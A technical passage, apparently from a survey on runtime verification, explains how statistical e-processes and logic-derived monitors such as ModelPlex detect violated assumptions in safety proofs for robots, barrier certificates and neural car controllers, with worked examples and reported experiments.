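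100ᴺ × e^(−0.000099 t).

Each failure multiplies this score by 100, because a failure in any given hour is 100 times as likely at the higher rate. Between failures, the score halves about every 7,000 hours. If the true rate is r failures per hour, the expected score after t hours is e^(99(r − 0.000001)t), which is at most 1 for every r up to 0.000001. The score is therefore an e-process for the whole assumption, including rates below the limit.

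With α = 0.01, the monitor rejects the assumption when the score reaches 100. At the true rate, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.0001 × ln 100 − 0.000099 ≈ 0.00036

per hour, and it has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6. Dividing gives roughly 13,000 hours, which is a year and a half. As Ramdas (2026) proves in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, no test of independent observations with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter average time to rejection than this kind of calculation gives.

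Our score takes longer because it grows in jumps. The first failure can't raise it to 100, because the score has fallen below 1 by then. The second failure raises it to 100 if it comes within about the first 46,500 hours of the run. The average time to rejection is about 20,600 hours.

The jumps also make false alarms rarer than the limit allows. If the brakes' true failure rate is once per million hours, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is only about 0.1%, because the second failure usually takes it far past 100. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) uses an exact version of Ville's result to design more powerful threshold tests.

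Supporting the assumption takes much longer than rejecting it. If the brakes average more than one failure per million hours, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is below e^(−T/1,000,000). The designers need about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years, to reduce that limit to 5%. A thousand robots could collect those hours in 125 days, but the designers would then have to assume that the robots' brakes are alike and fail independently. If one failure occurs, they need 4.7 million hours in total. Brakes that average exactly one failure per million hours satisfy the assumption, but they have only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure.

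This asymmetry arises because the time to rejection depends on the true failure rate, while the time needed for support depends on the assumed one. If the brakes fail about once every 10,000 hours, the designers can soon reject the assumed rate. To support it, they need a failure-free period long enough to make even a rate just above one per million hours implausible. After 46,000 failure-free hours, they can reject a rate of one per 10,000 hours at the 1% level. But brakes that fail once per 500,000 hours, twice as often as assumed, would have a 91% chance of running that long without a failure.

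Small violations also take a long time to detect. If the true rate is one per 500,000 hours, even the best test needs at least 12 million hours on average. The score above might never detect this violation, because its logarithm grows on average only if failures come more often than once per 46,500 hours. Designers can avoid this by dividing the initial stake among several scores, each with a different guess at the true rate. The total is still an e-process. If the guess of one per 10,000 hours gets half the stake, its score has to reach 200 instead of 100, which adds about 1,900 hours to the growth-rate estimate. With infinitely many guesses that come ever closer to one per million hours, the monitor eventually rejects the assumption with probability 1 whenever the true rate is above the limit. A test that does this for every alternative has *power one*.

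### Which sets of distributions can be tested

Genin and Kelly call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if, for every limit on the chance of error, some method respects the limit and converges to the hypothesis exactly when it is true. They prove that, under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are the *open* sets of distributions, so the refutable ones are the *closed* sets. Safety properties are likewise the closed sets of traces. Here, two distributions are close if every practicable test gives nearly the same results on both. For the scanner, this means that the two loss probabilities are close.

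A test can refute the assumption that the loss probability is at most 1%, because the probabilities it allows form a closed set. The assumption that the loss probability is below 1% allows a set that is not closed, because 0.9%, 0.99%, 0.999% and so on approach 1%, which is excluded. A scanner that loses exactly 1% of readings violates this assumption, but no test with a limited risk of false alarms can reliably detect the violation. A test can refute the assumption that the probability is exactly 1% but cannot verify it, since any test likely to confirm it would also be likely to confirm a value extremely close to it.

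Dembo and Peres (1994) studied a weaker requirement, under which a test may revise its verdict as long as, with probability 1, it eventually settles on the right one. They proved that such a test exists if the assumption and its alternative are both countable unions of closed sets. The converse needs extra conditions, because exact measurements can distinguish some hypotheses that fail this criterion. For example, if a sensor always outputs the same number, a single exact reading shows whether that number is rational, although the irrational numbers are not a countable union of closed sets. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, show that the criterion is necessary as well as sufficient when tests must work with readings of finite precision. The table adapts that paper's examples to the scanner.

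| Assumed loss probability | Alternative | What a test can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.9% | above 1.1% | both kinds of error are rare after a fixed number of readings |
| below 1% | above 1%, with exactly 1% excluded | wrong verdicts are rare, but no fixed number of readings is always enough |
| at most 1% | above 1% | false alarms are rare, and the test eventually rejects every violation |
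| a rational number | a rational number plus √2 | the right verdict in the limit, with no common bound on errors |
| a rational number | an irrational number | no test settles on the right verdict |

The third row also improves on the earlier monitor for assumption 5, which compared the share of lost readings with 1% and never settled if the true probability was exactly 1%. Boeken and colleagues use a margin that shrinks with the number of readings n:

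√( ln(π²n² / 6α) / 2n ).

Suppose losses are independent and a monitor outputs "violated" only while the share exceeds 1% by more than this margin. Its chance of ever giving a false alarm is then at most α, and with probability 1 it eventually settles on the right verdict, even if the true loss probability is exactly 1%. With α = 0.01, the margin after a million readings is 0.4 percentage points.

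For independent observations from a single distribution, Ramdas shows that a power-one test with limited false alarms exists exactly when there is a countable list of events such that every alternative makes at least one of them more probable than any distribution in the assumption does. Each event must depend on a fixed number of observations. If a test exists, the events "the test has rejected by observation n" form such a list, because their probability stays below α under the assumption and approaches 1 under any alternative. Conversely, given such a list, we can build a test by turning each event into a bet, repeating the bet on fresh observations and dividing the stake among all the bets.

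The event used to test an assumption may have to involve several observations. Suppose the assumption is that a sensor is stuck at some unknown value, and the alternative is that its readings are spread evenly over a range. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) uses this example to show that a single reading can be useless, while two different readings refute the assumption.

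### Averages without a bound

In 1956 Bahadur and Savage showed that no useful test exists for an average if nothing limits how large single values can be. Suppose the designers assume that the scanner's position errors average zero, and they test this by measuring the errors against marks on the floor. The errors actually average 5 cm to the right. A second scanner is identical except that once in a billion readings it errs by 50,000 km to the left, so its errors average zero and it satisfies the assumption. Over a month, the two scanners will almost certainly behave alike, so any test that usually rejects the assumption for the first would also usually reject it for the second, which would be a false alarm. The same argument applies to longer runs if we make the huge error rarer and larger.

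Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a general version in *Power-one sequential tests for $\mathcal{P}$ against $\mathcal{P}^c$*. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation, which was the growth rate in the brake example. Suppose an assumption is false but includes distributions arbitrarily close to the true one by this measure. Then any test that rejects the assumption with probability at most α when it is true also rejects it with probability at most α in this case.

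A warehouse scanner is never wrong by 50,000 km, so the designers can state a limit on its errors, which makes the assumption testable. The limit also affects how many readings a test needs. If errors can reach 100 m, one such error in 2,000 readings would cancel the 5 cm, and with α = 0.01 any test needs at least 9,200 readings on average. If errors can't exceed 1 m, the minimum average falls to 94.

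For a quantity that can't be negative, such as the operator's response time, a test can reject "the average is at most 10 seconds" without assuming an upper limit on response times, because rare huge values only raise the average. Rejecting "the average is at least 10 seconds" requires such a limit, because a few extremely long responses could still occur and raise the average. Both results assume that response times are independent and share one distribution, because without a probability model no finite record can refute a claim about a long-run average.

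### Testing independence

Assumption 6 includes the independence of losses. Suppose the scanner instead loses readings in bursts, with a loss probability of 50% after a lost reading and about 0.5% after one that arrives. It still loses 1% of readings in the long run, so counting losses doesn't reveal the problem. But the probability of losing any given three readings in a row is 0.25%, compared with one in a million under assumption 6. In the earlier example, where the robot can hit somebody only after three consecutive losses, the guarantee would be worth very little. A likelihood ratio that tests for bursts is multiplied by 50 each time one loss directly follows another. With α = 0.01, its growth rate implies rejection after about 260 readings, or a little over four minutes.

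Suppose the designers don't know the loss probability and assume only that losses are independent with some fixed probability. The usual way to build a score, a *martingale test*, then fails. In this test, each observation multiplies the score by a factor whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. Let the factor be x if the next reading is lost and y if it arrives. The expected value must be at most 1 for every possible loss probability, including values close to 0 and 1, so neither x nor y can exceed 1 and the score can never grow.

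In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove this for *exchangeable* sequences, whose probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Independent losses with a fixed probability are one example. The researchers also construct an e-process that does work. Its value is the probability of the record under a model with memory, divided by the highest probability that any fixed loss rate gives the record. That highest probability is at least the probability under the true rate, so the e-process never exceeds the likelihood ratio against the true rate, and that ratio has an expected value of at most 1. The e-process can grow quickly. For example, if the model with memory has a 2% chance of switching between losses and arrivals at each reading, 50 losses followed by 50 arrivals give a value above 10²⁷.

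Ramdas and colleagues detect sequences in which each observation depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. No test detects every departure from exchangeability. For example, if only the first reading has a different loss probability, only one observation in a run depends on that probability.

*Conditional* independence is harder to test. An example is Yang and colleagues' assumption that people with the same past move alike wherever the robot has been. If positions are continuous, no two people have exactly the same past, so we can't compare people who differ only in where the robot has been. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the distributions, no finite-precision test can settle such an assumption, even in the limit. It helps to require that similar pasts lead to similar distributions of future movements, to a degree that is uniform across all the distributions considered.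 A test with limited false alarms then exists if the observations are independent samples.

### Monitorability of stochastic systems

In runtime verification, Sistla, Žefran and Feng defined monitorability for systems that behave randomly and have hidden states. Their definition treats the probabilities as known and covers when a monitor can tell whether the current run satisfies a property. A system is *monitorable* for a property if, for every ε above zero, some monitor rejects violating runs with probability at least 1 − ε and satisfying runs with probability at most ε. It is *strongly monitorable* if a single monitor has zero probability of either kind of error.

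Suppose the robot sends a single request. With probability 1/1,000 the operator has left for good, and otherwise he answers at each step with probability 1/2. A monitor that rejects after 20 silent steps rejects every run without an answer, and wrongly rejects about one in a million of the others. Waiting longer makes this error arbitrarily small, so "an answer eventually comes" is monitorable in this system, although no prefix can refute it. This conclusion relies on the stated probabilities. A monitor with no information about the hidden model can't be strong for properties of the form "again and again", according to *Online Monitoring $\omega$-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020).

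Someone who doubts the model needs to compare it with alternatives. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2015) consider two fully specified models, one of which produces the observations. The models are *distinguishable* if a monitor can identify the right one from a single run with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Kiefer and Sistla prove that two models are distinguishable exactly when some set of infinite traces has probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other. A program can check this in polynomial time. The result also corrects an earlier claim that monitorability is undecidable for finite-state systems. Deciding strong monitorability, by contrast, is PSPACE-complete.

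Two different models can be impossible to tell apart from a single run, however long. For example, if two scanners differ only in how often they lose the first reading after being switched on, it takes many restarts to tell which is which. A designer who can write down both the assumed model and a worrying alternative can check whether the two are distinguishable before the robot starts work.

### Classifying assumption 6

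Assumption 6 is never refutable in the strict sense, but whether a statistical test can reject it depends on how it fails. The table uses α = 0.01 and a score designed for each violation. The numbers of readings in the first three rows are calculated from growth rates, so the real averages are somewhat higher.

| What the scanner really does | Can a test reject assumption 6? | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
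| loses 2% of readings, independently | yes | about 1,200 |
| loses 1.1% of readings, independently | yes | about 94,000 |
| loses 1% of readings, in the bursts described above | yes | about 260 |
| drops exactly every hundredth reading | yes | at most 200 |
| has a different loss probability for the first reading only | not reliably | – |

In the fourth row, the score divides its stake among the 100 possible starting points of the pattern and reaches 100 at the second loss.

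No single test can detect every violation. If assumption 6 is true, a monitor with α = 0.01 has at least a 99% chance of never rejecting it, so there must be infinite sequences of losses and arrivals on which the monitor never rejects. A scanner that reproduced one of these sequences from a stored list would violate assumption 6, since nothing about its losses would be random, but the monitor would never raise an alarm. The designers therefore have to decide which violations would endanger the proof and divide the stake among those. If three losses in a row would break the proof, they should bet mainly on bursts.

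### A monitor for learned barrier certificates

Some safety proofs for random systems rest on a single assumption about averages. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that gives each state a non-negative number, which is at least 1 at every unsafe state. From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its current value. Ville's inequality then implies that a system starting in state x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). If B(x₀) is 0.02, for example, this probability is at least 98%.

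Engineers can check the first two conditions by examining B, but the condition on expected values depends on how the real system moves. If a neural network has learned B from data, that condition may be false from the start or become false when the environment changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests the condition during operation. Before each step, the monitor sets a stake λ based on recent changes in B. After the step, it multiplies its score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B over that step. If the certificate is valid, δ is at most zero on average, so the score is an e-process.

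For a class of assumptions that constrain the average of the next observation given the past, *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (2026) proves that no e-process does better than a suitable product of such bets. The difficulty with exchangeability therefore doesn't arise for these assumptions.

For each case, Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 5%. They made one valid certificate invalid by adding a disturbance from step 100 on. Another certificate, fitted to samples, was invalid from the start.

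| Case | Certificate | Highest alarm rate for any starting state | Starting states with an alarm rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | valid | 0.9% | none |
| System 2 | valid | 0% | none |
| System 2 with disturbance | invalid | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| System 3 | invalid | 96.3% | 79.0% |

A simpler monitor that tracks only how far B has risen since the start had an alarm rate above 5% for just 18.1% and 24.0% of starting states in the two invalid cases. But a monitor can exceed that rate and still miss most runs. In another experiment, which used a higher threshold early in each run, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in about 47% of all runs in each invalid case. An alarm also doesn't mean that an accident is near, since none of the disturbed runs of System 2 became unsafe.

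Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands and a constant sideways push, and stopped the arm at each alarm. To get earlier alarms, they lowered the threshold at the start of each run. This weakens the guarantee, raising the bound on false alarms to about 27% with their settings. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs, and it raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm reduced the number of runs in which it left its workspace from 83 to 19, while completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. Most of the exits the monitor missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

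## Making sure the alarm comes before the harm

A monitor can refute an assumption too late to prevent harm. If the operator misses the three-step deadline of assumption 2, the waiting robot's warning light still has more than half a minute of battery left, which is plenty of time. But a person who breaks into a run may reach the robot within a second. The designers therefore need to work out what they can be sure of before the alarm goes off, and what the robot can still do once it does.

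### What a silent monitor certifies

Suppose the designers have a model of the robot that accepts every input, and they have proved that the model satisfies a safety guarantee G whenever its inputs satisfy an assumption A. A monitor raises an alarm as soon as the inputs form a bad prefix of A. So far the monitor has raised no alarm, and the robot has behaved as the model allows.

While the monitor has raised no alarm, the inputs so far can still continue in a way that satisfies A. By the proof, the resulting trace satisfies G, so the robot has not broken the guarantee so far. This is the same argument that extended the proof to the assumption's safety closure.

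For a guarantee against collisions, this adds little, since a bump sensor would also show that the robot hasn't collided so far. The proof is more useful for predicting the future, because it implies that the robot will stay safe as long as the inputs satisfy A.

Sometimes the guarantee still holds at the step where the assumption first fails. Suppose the robot chooses each output before it reads the input of the same step, and the guarantee restricts only outputs, as in "the robot never leaves its marked lane". When the first forbidden input arrives, the robot has already chosen its output for that step. It would have chosen the same output if a permitted input had arrived, and the guarantee would then have held, so the output is safe. This argument doesn't cover "the robot never hits a person", because that guarantee also depends on where people go. A person who covered five metres in one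 step could violate the assumption and the guarantee at the same observation.

Abadi and Lamport always require this extra step, so that the guarantee can become false only after the assumption does. They had earlier required only that the guarantee hold if the assumption holds. They explain that this plain form allows a system to break its guarantee first if the environment breaks the assumption later. For example, a robot that hits somebody on Monday would meet such a specification if somebody else ran on Tuesday.

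Once the assumption has failed, the proof no longer guarantees anything, and actual systems can misbehave. Abadi and Lamport, for example, mention hardware queues that can enter unstable states and behave unpredictably if their inputs change at the wrong moment.

The certificate also covers only the inputs that reach the monitor. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) extends the contract "if A, then G" with "if not A, then an alarm". The monitor sits inside the program and receives inputs only after a software library has processed them. The paper tries this on a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. The contract assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, with coordinates in the usual ranges and times that never decrease. One version of the program reads number after number and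 ignores line breaks, while the other reads a line at a time and uses its first three numbers.

| Version | Somebody adds an altitude to each line | Somebody removes the line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reads number after number | wrong result, very likely with a stream of alarms | right result, no alarm |
| Reads line by line | right result, no alarm | wrong result, no alarm |

In the bottom right case, the program treats the whole journey as one line and uses only its first point. The monitor raises no alarm because that point is valid. The library has hidden the violation, just as a missing sensor hides low friction. Sokolsky and colleagues check in advance that the monitor never raises an alarm on correct input, but this check doesn't cover the violations it misses. They suggest adding the number of points at the end of the input so that the monitor can detect missing points.

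### What the robot can still do after an alarm

After an alarm, the robot needs a *fallback*, such as an emergency stop, that is safe to start from any state the robot could be in at that moment. The fallback can't rely on the assumption that has just failed, so it must rely on a weaker one.

Assumption 1 is that people move at no more than 2 m/s. The robot also drives at 2 m/s and makes one observation a second. It may keep driving towards a person only if it could still stop in time by braking at the next observation. Before that observation, the robot and the person could close the gap between them by up to 4 m. Stopping takes up another 1.5 m, as in the original proof, so the robot must brake if the person is less than about 5.5 m away.

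Suppose a person 5.6 m away suddenly runs towards the robot at 3 m/s. At the next observation, the monitor correctly refutes assumption 1, but the alarm comes too late to be useful because the person is now only 0.6 m away and the robot would need about 2 m to stop in time.

The designers can make the monitor useful by adding the assumption that people accelerate by at most 1 m/s². Somebody who was within the speed limit at the last observation can then travel at most 2.5 m before the next one, and can reach at most 3 m/s. If the robot now brakes for anybody within 6.7 m, and for anybody above 2 m/s at any distance, it always stops in time. People's eventual speed no longer matters, because the robot stops at the first alarm. With the monitor, the designers can therefore replace the limit on speed with a limit on acceleration, provided the robot brakes for people 1.2 m farther away.

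A monitor could refute the new assumption too, but perhaps only when a cyclist is already in front of the robot. Adding another monitor and fallback would not solve this, because the robot would still ultimately depend on some assumption whose violation it would detect too late. The designers should choose this last assumption because it is credible, not because a monitor can refute it.

Ferrando and colleagues give an example with no lead time. They proved that a cruise control would brake when necessary, assuming that the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions. For their original program, this assumption and a similar one cut the model checker's work from 949 states to 355. A modified version, which never overrides the driver, needs the assumption because the car can't brake if the driver keeps accelerating. In a simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash, and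 the monitor reported the violation as it happened. Ferrando and colleagues say that the system should then hand control to a human or a fail-safe system, or reason again about whether it is still safe. All of these responses take time, and a fail-safe system that brakes would override the driver, which the modified program was written not to do.

### A lane change with a mistake in it

Seshia works through an assumption about other traffic. A self-driving car travels at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which may pull out. The lanes are 3 m wide and the cars 2 m wide, so cars in the middle of adjacent lanes are 1 m apart. Seshia assumes a braking distance of 40 m. He concludes that the car is safe if the nearest slow car, A, moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one, B, at less than 0.5 m/s. The other slow cars don't matter because they are further away than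 the braking distance.

His calculation wrongly gives the car 2 seconds to stop. A car covers 40 m in 2 seconds at a constant 20 m/s, but a car that brakes evenly from that speed averages 10 m/s, so it needs 4 seconds. To stop in 2 seconds, it would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice as hard as a 40 m stop requires.

Seshia doesn't state how far ahead A and B are, but his thresholds fit distances of 20 m and 40 m, assuming neither car may close the 1 m gap before the self-driving car arrives. The table shows the thresholds recalculated for constant braking.

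| Slow car | Arrival at constant speed | Seshia's threshold | Arrival with even braking | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 m ahead | 1 s | 1 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.85 m/s |
| B, 40 m ahead | 2 s | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.25 m/s |

A slow car could also hit the self-driving car from the side as it passes, so using 0.25 m/s for both would be more cautious.

The mistake could cause an accident. Suppose B is 35 m ahead and drifts across at 0.4 m/s, and the self-driving car brakes at once. The car reaches B after 2.6 seconds, when B has moved just over a metre sideways, and hits it at 7 m/s (ignoring B's own forward speed). B has obeyed Seshia's assumption throughout.

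No monitor of the other cars would have caught this error, because those cars never violated the assumption. The mistake is in the step from the assumption to the guarantee. A machine-checked proof would have exposed it. A monitor that compared the car's own braking with the supposed two-second stop could also have exposed it, but only after the car first braked hard.

Seshia says assumptions should take little computation to monitor, ideally a fixed amount of time and memory however long the run. They should also fail well before the guarantee does, so that the system has time to react, for example by switching to a mode with a weaker guarantee. Limits on sideways speed take little computation to monitor, but here they give too little warning, even with the corrected thresholds. If B swerves out at 1 m/s, the alarm comes at once, but B closes the gap within a second and the self-driving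 car needs four seconds to stop. Driving more slowly would help more than a better monitor. At 10 m/s, the same brakes stop the car in 2 seconds and 10 m, so most of the slow cars are too far ahead to matter.

Seshia describes an algorithm that includes warning time in the run-time checks for controllers generated from temporal-logic specifications. It builds a graph of all the ways the environment could force a violation, then cuts every path at least T steps before the violation. Each cut becomes a condition of the form "if the situation is now a, the next one is not b", which a monitor can check by comparing two successive observations. In his example, a car must keep another car in sight while a third may block its view. With T = 1, the algorithm returns three such conditions, each of which fails at least one step before the view could be lost. A larger T gives earlier warnings but also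 forbids more moves that might have been harmless. Seshia notes that the method is hard to scale.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

Working out by hand what to monitor invites mistakes like the one above. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor's formulas from the verified model with a theorem prover, a program that accepts only steps that follow from fixed logical rules. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a very simple car. It moves along a line, its position p must stay above zero, and its controller can set the velocity v directly. The controller runs at least once every T seconds. In the model, each cycle has two parts:

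- The controller chooses any v with p + Tv > 0 and restarts a clock t.
- The car moves at velocity v until the controller runs again, after at most T seconds.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X can prove that p then stays positive forever. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule p + Tv > 0, so a real controller, which may be a neural network, only has to obey the rule each time it makes a choice. ModelPlex turns this into a formula about values before and after the choice, with a plus sign for the values after:

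p⁺ = p, p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.

The derivation starts from the statement "some run of the model's controller leads from the old values to the new ones". The prover replaces each instruction with its logical meaning. "Choose any v" becomes "there is a v", the test becomes the condition p + Tv > 0, and restarting the clock becomes t⁺ = 0. The position doesn't change during the choice, so p⁺ = p. The chosen v must be the new velocity v⁺, so the prover substitutes v⁺ for v and drops "there is a v". The result is arithmetic that a computer can evaluate in an instant.

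This is the *controller check*. With T = 0.5 seconds and the car at 3 m, it accepts any velocity above −6 m/s. If the controller chooses −8 m/s, the software replaces the command with a safe one, such as zero. The check always comes in time because the software discards the unsafe command before it reaches the motor.

The *model check* covers the whole cycle, including the movement. The prover solves the equation of motion, which says that the car is at p + vs after s seconds, and obtains

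p + Tv⁺ > 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and p⁺ = p + v⁺t⁺.

If the car starts at 3 m and drives at −4 m/s for half a second, it should arrive at 1 m. If it arrives at 0.6 m, the model is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm while the car is still safe. If it arrives at −0.2 m, the alarm is still correct, but the car has already crossed the line. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive observations passes the model check, the system is safe at each of those observations.

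Monitoring the guarantee itself, p > 0, would be simpler but would give no warning. A car at 1 m with a velocity of −4 m/s satisfies the guarantee, but half a second later it is at −1 m.

For earlier warnings, ModelPlex has a *prediction check*. It requires a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model, and it rejects any command that could become unsafe within that limit before the next cycle. If the car's real velocity can differ from the chosen one by up to δ, the command must satisfy

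p + T(v⁺ − δ) > 0.

With δ = 1 m/s, the car at 3 m may choose only velocities above −5 m/s. The limit δ serves the same purpose as the limit on people's acceleration in the warehouse. Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible without some such limit.

In one simulation, a water tank's controller ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller check rejected an unsafe command and the tank drained instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the model allowed. The model check detected this at 14 seconds, after the excess had entered the tank. The tank didn't overflow, but only because the disturbance was small.

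Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, add theorems about the fallback. If the controller check fails, a fallback command restores the guarantee, because the bad command has not yet had any physical effect. If the model check fails, the theorem covers only a fallback that begins when the violation starts. The monitor reports the violation after that moment, and as they point out, a physical system can't go back and try something else.

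Comparing only two observations at a time can delay the alarm further. In an example from the 2018 paper, another aircraft should fly at a constant speed of 0.5, which a sensor measures to within 0.1. Two correct measurements can differ by 0.2, so the monitor has to accept any change up to that size. If the speed drifts slowly, each pair of measurements passes the check, and the general limit on undetected drift grows to 2.2 after ten steps, more than four times the intended speed. Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying forward a range of possible true speeds, which each new measurement can narrow.

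ModelPlex resembles Simplex, an older design that switches from an experimental controller to a trusted one when something goes wrong. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs because its monitors have correctness proofs and also check whether the physical world follows the model. This check can be inconvenient because the physical world may deviate from the model most of the time.

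### A simulator that didn't match the model

Prebet and colleagues applied ModelPlex to a neural network that drives a car on a simulated motorway. They proved in KeYmaera X that the car never collides with another car in its lane, however long the journey, if its controller follows certain rules. In the proof, both cars may accelerate and brake freely within fixed limits, and the controlled car may react at irregular intervals of up to T seconds.

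Suppose the controlled car is at position x with speed v, and the car ahead is at x′ with speed v′. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, the car ahead can brake at up to B, and each car has length L. To stay safe, the controlled car must be able to stop behind the place where the car ahead would come to rest:

x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B).

For example, if both cars drive at 30 m/s, b is 4 m/s², and B is 5 m/s², the gap between them must exceed 22.5 m. If the controlled car doesn't brake at once, the rule adds the distance it may gain before its next decision.

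The simulator supplied with the task behaved differently from its written specification. "Brake" always slows a moving car in the specification, but in the default configuration it lowered a *target* speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore get a new target of 15 m/s and accelerate. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with an action that really brakes.

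They then tested two safeguards based on the controller check. One replaces an unsafe action with the fallback. The other chooses the action that the network rates highest among those that pass the check. In 1,000 runs in which the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network crashed 996 times on its own and never with either safeguard. All these runs began in states from which the proved controller can avoid a crash.

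Prebet and colleagues also used a verification tool to search for situations where the network breaks the safety rule. The tool returned thousands of regions of such situations, and they ran simulations starting from a representative of each. They did the same for a second network, which they had trained with frequent emergency stops.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in which the network breaks the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
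| Crashes in the simulator's normal traffic | 538 (3.6% of regions) | 4,852 (44%) |
| Crashes when the car ahead makes an emergency stop | 3,593 (24%) | 8,713 (79%) |

Every run started where the network was known to make a mistake, so these percentages aren't accident rates. They also don't show that the second network was worse. It had no crashes from 1,000 sampled starting states with the car ahead making an emergency stop, even without a safeguard. But zero crashes in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%, and the search shows where such crashes could come from.

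For the second network, 181 of the crashes in normal traffic and 40 of those with an emergency stop would have happened even if the car had braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The cause was again the simulator, which calculates movement in small time steps. With smaller steps, these crashes during emergency braking disappeared.

### Loosening a monitor that keeps raising the alarm

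The safeguard that chooses among the network's actions normally includes a model check and intervenes only while the world behaves as modelled, because otherwise the proof doesn't support its choices. In this simulator, the check would have failed in most states and switched the safeguard off, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed it. It now tests only whether the proof covers the car's current state, not whether the car reached that state in a way the model allows. They also had to change the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside it.

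This was a reasonable way to get the safeguard working, but it gives up most of the warning time. If a car with the original "brake" action were 100 m behind another car, the full model check would raise an alarm the first time the car sped up after a command to brake, with plenty of room left. The relaxed check would not raise one until the gap was almost too small. The safeguard would then order the car to brake, and the car might accelerate. The fallback would depend on the part of the model that the earlier observations had refuted. Prebet and colleagues replaced the original "brake" action before their tests, so their results don't have this fault.

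A run that passes the full check is safe because the proof applies to it. Once the check is relaxed, the proof applies only if the simulator follows the model in the respects that matter, which the check no longer tests. So the 1,000 runs without a crash are good evidence about this simulator, but they don't extend the proof to other simulators.

Designers can loosen a monitor without losing the guarantee if they first prove the guarantee for the weaker assumption that the new monitor tests. Sometimes the existing proof already covers that assumption. The motorway proof, for example, holds for every positive speed limit, so designers can raise the limit without a new proof, but they would need one to allow cars that roll backwards.

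To get fewer alarms, the system usually has to become more cautious. In the example of the car on a line, designers who want fewer alarms about small differences in position can change the model so that the real velocity may differ from the chosen one by up to δ. The model check then accepts any position within δt⁺ of the predicted one, but the controller has to obey the stricter rule p + T(v⁺ − δ) > 0. Mitsch and Platzer do the same for the water tank, adding sensor errors, an inaccurate clock and a disturbed flow to the model. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, but the controller has to fill the tank more slowly.
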